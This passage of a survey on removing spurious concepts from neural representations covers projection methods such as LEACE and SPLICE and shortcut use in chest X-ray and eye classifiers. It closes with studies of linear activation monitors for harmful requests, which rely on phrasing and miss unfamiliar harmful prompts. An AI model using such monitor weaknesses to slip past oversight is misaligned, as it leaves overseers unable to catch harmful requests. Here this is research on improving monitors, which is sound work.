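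majority: (2/3)y + (1/3)y = y

minority: (2/3)(2y) − (1/3)y = y.

No probe can learn more about the concept from the mixture's output than from the label alone. A flexible probe could recover the concept perfectly from the clean output, because the size of that output distinguishes majority from minority examples. The mixture also has the larger margin, 1.34 versus 1. Both parts of the training objective can therefore favour the encoder that uses the concept.

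Kumar and colleagues consider a frozen representation followed by a trainable linear layer. Under the assumptions of their lemma for main-task classifiers, they prove that some layer always keeps part of the concept, has a larger main-task margin than the clean layer and leaves the probe's accuracy the same. With further assumptions about the points nearest the boundary, this layer also does better on the combined adversarial objective.

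Adversarial training on MultiNLI lowered the spuriousness score (which compares minority accuracy with a clean classifier's) but left it well above zero. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about κ, the same accuracy it would have on a perfectly clean representation. On both sets of tweets, the score hardly improved. None of the λ values tried, from 0.00001 to 2, brought the score to zero. On the number-word data, the score was zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training, so the method seems to have created the reliance in that case.

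In another test, they trained clean classifiers at κ = 0.5 and then continued with adversarial training on correlated data. The spuriousness score rose, but this is weaker evidence against the method because ordinary training on the same data might also have raised the score.

As a sanity check for any removal method, Kumar and colleagues propose applying it to a classifier that does not use the concept and confirming that the resulting classifier does not use it either. The check is useful because it requires no knowledge of which features belong to the concept. However, a method that does nothing also passes, so a removal method should also reduce reliance on the concept in a classifier that does use it.

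### LEACE and SPLICE

INLP needs many projections because each probe finds only one direction, which may not be the best one. A single projection is enough to prevent every linear classifier from predicting the concept with a lower loss than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the projection that does this with the least change to the representation.

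Let c_p be the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the representation z and the concept label. Linear guardedness holds exactly when these covariances are all zero, so the projection P must satisfy P c_p = 0. Among the matrices that do, LEACE minimises the average squared distance between Pz and z. For centred data the solution is

P = W⁻¹ U Uᵀ W.

W first whitens the representation, U Uᵀ then removes the direction W c_p and keeps everything at right angles to it, and W⁻¹ finally undoes the whitening. Erasing a two-valued concept removes one direction from the representation.

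LEACE takes no account of the main task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. If c_m is the vector of covariances between the representation and the task label, their method, SPLICE, requires both P c_p = 0 and P c_m = c_m. The solution with the least distortion is

P = W⁻¹ V (Uᵀ V)⁻¹ Uᵀ W,

where the columns of V span W c_m and every direction at right angles to both W c_m and W c_p. SPLICE removes the same direction as LEACE, but slides points along a different angle, so that the covariance with the task label stays intact. Later papers call the method SPLINCE.

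A small example shows what these projections do to a clean classifier. Let the task and concept values each be −1 or +1, equal to their labels, with κ = 0.9. Then c_p = (0.8, 1) and c_m = (1, 0.8). The table includes mean projection, a simpler method that removes the direction between the average representations of the two concept values:

| Projection | New task value of (1, 1) | New task value of (1, −1) |
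|---|---|---|
| Deleting the concept coordinate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean projection | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| LEACE | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| SPLICE | 0.56 | 5.00 |

Only deleting the concept coordinate passes the sanity check. The other three methods all make a clean classifier depend on the concept, because each new task value is a multiple of

task value − 0.8 × concept value.

The subtraction is unavoidable because the task value alone predicts the concept with 90% accuracy, which violates linear guardedness. The projection has to cancel this correlation by mixing in some of the concept. Linear guardedness and a clean classifier therefore conflict whenever the label and the concept are correlated in the data used to fit the projection. If those data are balanced, the 0.8 becomes zero and all three methods delete only the concept coordinate.

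The concept can also remain predictable when the covariance is zero. In the example, the sign of the new task value still matches the label, so a threshold at zero would predict the concept with 90% accuracy. A probe trained with the logistic loss does not find this threshold, because the few minority points are nine times as far from zero as the majority points, and their influence on the fit exactly cancels the majority's.

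Some methods give up linear guardedness to preserve task information. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates task directions and concept directions together, so that it is less likely to remove information the two share. As the correlation in one experiment rose from 0.5 to 0.9, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.8% to 68.4% with ordinary training, but only from 81.5% to 80.3% with joint estimation. In the small example, a perfect version of this method would delete the concept coordinate and leave the task value unchanged.

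### When the choice of projection matters

The kernel of a projection is the set of directions it sends to zero. LEACE, SPLICE and mean projection have the same kernel for a two-valued concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that all projections with the same kernel give identical predictions if the last layer is refitted without regularisation. An invertible linear map connects any two of the projected datasets, so a refitted classifier can adjust its weights to compensate. In the example, all three projections keep the same number, up to a constant factor, and lose everything else.

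The theorem requires the loss to have a unique minimum. The logistic loss has no minimum when a flat boundary separates the classes, which is common when the representation is large and the training set is small. The choice of projection can then matter even without regularisation, because the max-margin classifier is sensitive to scale.

Scale also explains how SPLICE can help when the refitted layer has an L2 penalty. In the example, SPLICE's points are about 3.6 times as far from the origin as LEACE's, so the penalty suppresses the surviving task signal less after SPLICE.

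Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested this with two classification tasks. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors in Bias in Bios, with gender as the concept, and a multilingual encoder to recognise toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the concept. After each projection they refitted the last layer with an L2 penalty, then tested the classifier on data without the correlation. When the training correlation was strong, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL (a generalisation of mean projection).

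Projections differ more when nobody refits the last layer, as is usual with large language models. The researchers gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word was "he" instead of "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber", and a factual gender score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to remove the stereotype while keeping the factual gender.

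In the original models, one extra unit of stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. After any of the three projections, the multiplier was between 0.79 and 0.88. A value below 1 means that a male stereotype now made "he" slightly less likely, the same kind of overcorrection as in the small example. These were the multipliers for one unit of the factual score:

| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
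|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual signal than the other methods, but in the two Llama 2 models it amplified the signal well beyond its original strength. Similarly, when the researchers used it to remove smiling from the pixels of CelebA photographs while preserving glasses, it tended to lighten the area around the eyes of people without glasses and darken it for people with glasses.

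Winobias tests whether a model can tell which of two professions a pronoun refers to. SPLICE improved accuracy on it more than the other projections did in two of three Llama models, and the gain was largest for sentences that go against the stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance will help, and that SPLICE sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers.

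### What linear removal leaves behind

Linear guardedness concerns averages over the whole dataset, and the concept may still be easy to read within each task class. In the small example, LEACE gives examples labelled +1 a new task value of 0.2 if the concept is +1 and 1.8 if it is −1. Anyone who knows the label can therefore recover the concept perfectly. Across both classes, the covariance between the task value and the concept is zero because 0.9 × 0.2 equals 0.1 × 1.8.

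Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured this kind of leakage in October 2026. They used frozen features from a pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and from BERT for three text datasets: biographies of surgeons and nurses, tweets with dialect as the concept, and online comments with mentions of gender or sexual orientation as the concept. Leakage is a probe's balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100. After LEACE, an ordinary linear probe scored below 10 on every dataset. Stricter probes did much better:

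| Measure | Waterbirds | Biographies | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear leakage within task classes, original | 85.7 | 98.6 | 61.8 | 51.9 |
| Linear leakage within task classes, after LEACE | 72.4 | 95.1 | 38.1 | 33.4 |
| Nonlinear leakage, original | 79.8 | 98.9 | 56.0 | 42.8 |
| Nonlinear leakage, after LEACE | 74.6 | 98.1 | 55.1 | 36.0 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
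| Worst-group accuracy, after LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |

For the biographies, a linear probe given the occupation still identified gender with a balanced accuracy of about 97.5%. On most datasets, the removal barely reduced the accuracy of the nonlinear probes.

LEACE also lowered worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets, with the largest drop on Waterbirds. The worst group there must be one of the two waterbird groups, because overall accuracy was still 85.7% and each landbird group makes up 39% of the test images. The small example suggests that it is waterbirds on water, whose scores the overcorrection pushes closest to the boundary. Group-balanced retraining looks much better for this purpose, reaching 88.2% in Izmailov and colleagues' test of the same kind of pretrained network.

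SPLICE did no better than LEACE in this comparison, with worst-group accuracies within half a point of each other on all four datasets. The theorem about kernels predicts this, although the refitted layer had an L2 penalty. Pont and Garth standardised the projected features before fitting, which may have removed the difference in scale that helps SPLICE. On Waterbirds, LEACE reduced worst-group accuracy by 43 points, even though the overall geometry of the representation stayed about 85% similar to the original by a standard measure.

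Pont and Garth propose separating the task from the concept before removing the concept. They train a small nonlinear network to transform the representation so that the removal does less damage to the task, and then apply an existing removal method. With LEACE, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 13.7% to 74.5% and on the biographies from 59.5% to 81.6%. Nonlinear leakage rose slightly on all four datasets.

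*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) instead imposes the guardedness constraint separately within each task class. This works perfectly in the small example because the task value is constant within a class, so it has no covariance with the concept there, and the projection deletes only the concept coordinate. The remedy is less exact if the task feature varies with the concept inside a class, as it does when minority points are at 2y. The paper also notes that LEACE guarantees guardedness only on the sample used to fit it, since new data may have different covariances.

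### Nonlinear removal and its limits

A nonlinear probe can detect a concept that a linear probe misses, because the concept's groups may have the same average but different distributions. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for women and is −1 or +1 equally often for men. Both averages are 0, so the coordinate has no covariance with gender, but its absolute value determines gender exactly.

To block nonlinear probes, a method has to match the full distributions of the representations across concept groups. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger learn a projection that makes the groups' representations as hard to distinguish as possible. Their measure of the difference between the groups is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information.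 *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original representation from the code and the concept value. If both goals are met, even nonlinear probes cannot recover the concept from the code.

Such protection can also remove information the task needs. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) removes a concept gradually and tracks how much task information is lost. The trade-off was better for more capable models, whose representations keep concepts more separate. In Pont and Garth's comparison, the KRaM method cut nonlinear leakage on Waterbirds to 40.7, by far the lowest of the existing methods, but its worst-group accuracy was only 9.1%. However, Pont and Garth chose each method's settings for low linear leakage, so their comparison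 doesn't show how well the nonlinear methods can prevent nonlinear leakage.

Some loss of information is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the new representation and the concept, so no probe can predict the concept from the new one. The paper proves that the new representation can retain at most H(X | A) bits of information about the original representation X, where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept A is known. The proof assumes that X takes finitely many values and that each value occurs with only one value of the concept.

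Suppose the representation consists of just the label and the concept, each evenly split, with κ = 0.9. It contains 1.47 bits, of which at most 0.47 can remain after perfect erasure of the concept.

Perfectly erasing the concept severely limits accuracy, to at most 60%. Predictions from the erased representation are independent of the concept, so they must be positive equally often for both concept values. If they are positive half the time, at least 40% of the examples with concept +1 get the wrong prediction, because 90% of those examples have the label +1. The same is true for concept −1. No other rate of positive predictions allows higher accuracy.

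A clean classifier could get all of these examples right and still fail the test of perfect erasure, because its correct predictions are correlated with the concept. Perfect erasure makes sense when decisions must be unrelated to gender, but not when the goal is only to stop a classifier from using gender.

### How removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can increase a model's errors even if the task features are undamaged. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where training picks the weight vector with the smallest norm that fits the data.

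Suppose the true target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. A model without access to s learns the weights (2, 0), since z₂ is 0 in that example. A model with access to s finds a solution with a smaller norm, with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Since s contains z₂, its predictions equal 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight on z₂ is 2, so the model that uses s is more accurate whenever α is between 0 and 4.

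The spurious feature helps here because it happens to carry information about a direction missing from the training data, but it can also make predictions worse. With a third feature, a target of 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, the model that uses s gets the weight on z₂ exactly right and the weight on z₃ badly wrong. Removing s then raises the error for groups that vary mostly in z₂ and lowers it for groups that vary mostly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove that removing s may raise or lower the error even when the data are balanced so that s and the target are independent in both training and test data.

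The experiments tested small neural networks on pairs of handwritten digits and on CelebA, and a logistic regression on toxic comments. With the digits, the networks had to name the left one, and the spurious feature was the label of the right one, which matched the left one's label 90% of the time. On CelebA, they had to detect lipstick, and the spurious feature was a label for earrings. In the comments, the spurious feature was the presence of identity terms. Each model had only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples.

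| Dataset and group | With the feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits, pair does not match | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| CelebA, all | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| CelebA, earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| CelebA, lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Toxic comments, all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by about one point and greatly improved accuracy on the groups that break the correlation. The average favors keeping the feature because the test data had the same correlation as the training data. On such data, an imprecise classifier would benefit from the spurious feature simply because it helps predict the class, so the experiments do not isolate the mechanism in the theory. The networks without the feature also still received images containing the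 second digit or the earrings, and lacked only the explicit label for them.

For the last column, a model that used the feature assigned labels to a large set of unlabelled examples, and a model without it then trained on those labels as well. This recovered most of the lost average accuracy on the images and about half of it on the comments. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss on comments to biased annotations, such as a toxic label for a comment that merely called a user gay.

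Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a regression example with two overlapping spurious features, each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1. On CelebA, networks that had labels for both hair colour and earrings correctly classified 37.0% of the people who wore earrings but no lipstick. Without the hair-colour label, accuracy in that group fell to 33.3%.

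## Studies of medical-image classifiers and language-model monitors

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a classifier built for practical use relies on, and several may be correlated with the label at once. Researchers have closely studied classifiers that detect disease in medical images and classifiers that detect harmful requests or deception from a language model's activations.

In an early study of chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues (2018) reported that pneumonia classifiers had used the hospital an image came from. If one hospital treats sicker patients, recognising the hospital helps a classifier predict disease without any information about the lungs. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the hospital as its example of a shortcut. Another shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung. A classifier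 that relies on drains finds patients whom doctors have already treated and may miss untreated ones. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists drains alongside surgical skin markings and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray.

### Race in chest X-rays

Clinicians can see a drain on a chest X-ray, but they cannot identify the patient's self-reported race from the image. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models given only a patient's body-mass index reached 0.55, while image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar indexes, so body size is not the main explanation.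 *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes work that identified race from a histogram of pixel brightness, which discards all the anatomy.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether disease classifiers use this information. Their data were 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients at one Boston hospital. They trained linear classifiers on representations from six frozen encoders to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear regression predicted from the attribute, trained a new classifier and recorded the fall in AUROC. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, the subtraction moves the two groups' average representations to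 roughly the same point.

| Attribute | AUROC of a concept probe | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

How well a probe could decode an attribute was a poor predictor of how much performance fell when the attribute was removed. The odds ratio between attribute and finding, which compares the odds of the finding in patients with and without the attribute, was a better predictor. Its strength explained 50.6% of the variation in the falls. The attributes ranked in almost the same order across all six encoders, with rank correlations of at least 0.969, so the pattern seems to come from the data more than from any particular network.

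The odds ratio explains only part of the drop in performance. Age and race had nearly the same average association with the findings, yet removing age lowered performance by 0.012, eight times as much as removing race. Kim and colleagues point out that the association with race is concentrated in a few findings and mostly reflects other illnesses, while age has direct effects that are visible on an X-ray.

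These numbers measure how much accuracy an attribute adds, not how much the classifier relies on it. The researchers retrained the classifier after each removal, so a classifier that had put weight on sex without needing it would also have shown no fall in accuracy. Similarly, in Klein's toy example, adding the concept to the score changed the output but not the ranking. The fall for heart failure may instead overstate reliance. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs are signs of heart failure as well as findings to detect, so removing heart failure probably removes task features too.

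In these data, a linear classifier could gain very little accuracy from any shortcut through race. But the removal was only linear, and a small neural network could still decode race from what remained with an AUROC of 0.91. A fine-tuned network might therefore use information about race that a linear classifier could not.

### False positives at a shared threshold

A classifier can rank patients equally well within every racial group and still give more false alarms in one group than in another. Suppose that in one group, healthy patients' scores average 0 and ill patients' scores average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. In a second group, every score is 0.3 higher. AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. But with a threshold of 1 for everyone, 16% of healthy patients in the first group get a false alarm, compared with 24% in the second. The classifier also misses fewer ill patients in the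 second group, 10% rather than 16%.

X-ray classifiers often have similar AUROC across racial groups but different false-positive rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 models and found no significant racial difference in AUROC in any model at either of two hospitals. False-positive rates differed significantly in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. Pretraining encoders on racially balanced data did not reduce this difference, which had a median of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 points for encoders pretrained on the natural mix. The median was also similar whether the reports used in pretraining named the patient's race (10.2 points) or left out all demographic terms (9.2 points).

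A linear classifier with a small weight on race would shift scores in this way. A difference between the groups in age, severity or equipment would also do so, even if the classifier did not use race.

Kim and colleagues' main test of group differences cannot distinguish between these explanations. The AUROC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 after. But subtracting a group's average shifts all its members' scores equally, and AUROC within a group depends only on the order of those scores. The gap would therefore hardly change even if the classifier had relied on race, unless retraining altered the other weights. The gap also overstates the disparity, because the best group varies from finding to finding and some groups are small. Averaged over findings, AUROC ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767 across the groups.

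Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, looked at the false-positive rates themselves. They trained networks on two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and set one threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20% overall. They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The classifiers stayed the same. These were the false-positive rates for Black patients:

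| Label and collection | Original test set | Resampled test set |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 23% | 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs, CheXpert | 16% | 18% |
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | 15% | 16% |

A false positive for "no finding" means the classifier called an ill patient healthy. Resampling removed most of the disparity in these errors, so the classifier could have produced it without using race. The disparity for fluid around the lungs shrank less. Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the collection used to train the other. The rates for Black patients were nearly the same as those of the network trained on that collection, which again suggests that the mix of patients in the test set matters more than the correlations in the training set.

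In the 2026 results, the difference in false-positive rates between Black and White patients was still significant in 71 to 83 of 91 models when the researchers compared patients within strata finer than the hospital. This makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the mix of patients, although patients in the same stratum may still differ in other ways.

Glocker and colleagues also warn that a disease classifier may not use race even if a probe can decode it from the representation. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, they later found that single-disease classifiers encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that training on disease labels added little racial information.

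The most direct test would be to change only the patient's race in the image. Nobody knows how to do this, because nobody knows which features of the image indicate race.

### Age, sex and signs of disease

Researchers can at least compare similar patients when the correlated concept is age or sex. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) starts from the same ambiguity that affected the heart-failure result. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, the visible end of that nerve. If removing age from the representation makes a glaucoma classifier worse, the classifier may have been treating older eyes as diseased, or removing age may also have removed real signs of glaucoma.

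The proposed test works as follows:

1. Remove the age and sex directions from the representation, retrain the linear disease classifier and record the fall in AUROC.
2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, so that age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis.
3. Repeat the removal and retraining on these pairs alone.
4. Subtract the average fall from removing directions built with randomly reassigned ages and sexes, since removing any two directions may cost something.
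5. Repeat with 20 different pairings.

A shortcut should stop being useful in the matched pairs, so its removal should cost nothing there. If ageing and disease share features, the removal should still hurt. Sharma applied the test to frozen encoders, three for each of four tasks:

| Task | Largest fall, all patients | Extra fall after matching on age | Extra fall after matching on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
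| Glaucoma, PAPILA dataset | 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K dataset | 0.022 | up to 0.008 | at most 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | at most 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.022 | negligible | at most 0.001 |

Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every fall. Part of the fall on two tasks came from sex, so matching on age alone would have been misleading. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result that sex adds almost nothing on average, because a small effect on one finding can be hard to see in an average over ten.

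The table makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. To check that the test could detect shared features, Sharma moved the representations of diseased eyes half a standard deviation along the age direction to make them look older to the classifier. The fall on all patients grew from 0.022 to 0.125, but the extra fall in matched pairs was only 0.007. Sharma attributes this to the retrained classifier rebuilding most of the lost signal from other directions. A fall that disappears after matching could therefore still have come mostly from shared disease features. The test also gave false positives of up to 0.005 for a planted age shortcut in one of two encoders.

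A simpler check in the same paper needs only the classifier's scores. Among healthy eyes, a score that tracks the disease should not rise much with age. On PAPILA, where the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score was 0.26 with one of the frozen encoders. After Sharma fine-tuned the last layers of that encoder, the correlation rose to between 0.47 and 0.50, while AUROC stayed about the same (0.826 before, 0.827 to 0.837 after). Restricting the test to eyes of similar age lowered AUROC by 0.042 before fine-tuning and by about 0.10 after. On ODIR-5K, which is larger and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma, fine-tuning improved AUROC from 0.827 to about 0.91 and raised the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.15.

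Older people get glaucoma more often, so a screening tool might reasonably take age into account. Relying on the correlation between age and glaucoma in PAPILA is harder to defend, because much of it comes from how the researchers recruited healthy volunteers.

### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues asked whether a classifier that treats groups equally at one hospital will do so at another. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, four demographic attributes and six training methods, including group DRO and adversarial removal of the attribute. They measured the fairness gap as the difference between groups in the error most likely to delay treatment, which is a false positive for "no finding" and a false negative for a disease.

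With ordinary training, the false-negative rate for an enlarged heart at the original hospital differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap there with little loss of AUROC, but fairer classifiers were often less well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates less closely for some groups.

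The gains often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the two gaps were only weakly positively correlated. But when the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation was 0.98. One network trained on CheXpert to detect "no finding" had almost no gap between men and women on that dataset, but a gap of 3.2 points on MIMIC-CXR, because the false-positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

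Yang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose a network without data from the new hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, choosing the network whose representation encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest original gap. Adversarial removal was also the best training method by this measure. The p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 cases cannot produce. The test seems to have compared 1,000 bootstrap resamples instead, so the p-values do not show how strong the evidence is.

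Yang and colleagues treat the encoding of an attribute as a sign of shortcut use because encoding was correlated with fairness gaps across networks. For "no finding" and age, the correlation between how well a probe could decode age and the size of the fairness gap was 0.82. Kim and colleagues found no such pattern for race, and the encoder tied for the largest fall after race was removed had the smallest racial gap. However, Yang and colleagues trained whole networks and compared error rates at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues used frozen encoders and AUROC. The correlation across networks could also have other causes, such as training settings that affect both encoding and fairness. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger design, in which researchers train networks to encode the attribute more or less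 strongly and test whether fairness changes with it.

The transfer results don't show what went wrong at the new hospitals. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between sites in disease rates, in the images, and in how both varied across demographic groups. Any of these differences could widen a gap between groups, even for a classifier that did not use demographic information.

### Monitors for harmful requests

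Language-model monitors have the same problem. A common design is a linear classifier that reads a model's activations and flags harmful requests. It takes little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway. The training data usually combine harmful prompts from one collection with ordinary prompts from another, and the two collections differ in many ways besides harmfulness.

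Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such classifiers on the final-layer activations of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was above 98%. They then tested the classifiers on three unfamiliar collections:

| Harmful prompts used in training | Accuracy on the same collections | Ordinary prompts (Dolly) called benign | Harmful prompts (HarmBench) flagged | Harmful prompts (AdvBench) flagged |
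|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

The classifiers labeled most of the new harmful prompts benign. This makes them useless as filters at that threshold, but it does not show what they had learned, because the new prompts differ from the old ones in topic, length, phrasing and source. The classifiers might also give all the new prompts lower scores, in which case they could still rank harmful prompts above ordinary ones while missing nearly all the harmful ones.

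The researchers therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers labeled only 8% to 37% of these prompts benign. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts. Classifiers trained with Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, as their benign data labeled 83% to 100% of the paraphrases benign.

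The second edit is the better test of reliance because it changes the phrasing while the prompts stay harmless. It is good evidence that these classifiers relied on phrasing, but the size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, which produces some odd sentences, and its paraphrases may resemble Alpaca for reasons other than phrasing. A useful control would have been to paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way and check whether the classifiers then missed them.

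The classifiers were also sensitive to vocabulary. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. Wang and colleagues also found that counting words and short phrases was enough for 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections. This is stronger evidence about the data than about the classifiers, since two methods can reach the same accuracy with different features.

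When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct. The models could therefore recognise harmfulness, even though the classifiers trained on their activations relied on an easier feature. Phrasing and harmfulness were almost perfectly correlated in the original training data, so a classifier could fit the labels almost as well by using phrasing. Harmfulness was also among the weaker features in the planted contests.

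### Training on alarming but harmless prompts

One response is to choose training data in which vocabulary does not predict the label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained classifiers on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts use the same alarming words as its 200 unsafe ones. To test on unfamiliar prompts, Tsatsos held out one type of safe prompt at a time, together with the unsafe prompts that share its vocabulary. Tsatsos compared these classifiers with one that used only sequences of letters in the text.

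The second test set came from OR-Bench, which collects requests that sound harmful but are benign, along with toxic ones. In this table, the last column gives the share of the alarming but benign requests that the classifier flagged at its default threshold:

| Source of activations | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Alarming but benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
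| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the activation classifiers were much better than the text-only one, so they were doing more than matching keywords. On OR-Bench, they lost most of that advantage for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B but kept almost all of it for Qwen2.5-32B. The classifiers flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so their false alarms came mainly from requests that sound dangerous. These false-alarm rates are lower than the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found, but the prompts and models were different, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the training data.

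Tsatsos also found that a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts on OR-Bench. If the scores are roughly normal with the same spread, the average score for harmful prompts was about two standard deviations lower on OR-Bench. A similar shift could explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw. Resetting the threshold would restore some detection, but it would not make the classifier better at separating harmful requests from ones that only sound alarming.

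The study did not test the classifiers on edited prompts, so its results do not show which features the classifiers used on OR-Bench. The two benchmarks also define harm differently. XSTest labels a prompt by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse it, while OR-Bench relies on moderation judgments.

### Asking the model to classify before reading its activations

Models can judge harmfulness when asked, so another remedy is to ask the model first and then read its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message and applied a linear classifier at the instruction's last token. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's reply to the user does not change. Both researchers work at Zenity, a company whose monitors would benefit from the method.

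They used 13 benchmarks of ordinary chat, harmful requests and attempts to hijack a model, holding out each benchmark in turn. Nine contained malicious prompts, which the researchers ranked against a shared pool of benign ones. These are the average changes in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding no instruction:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
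| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no definition | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

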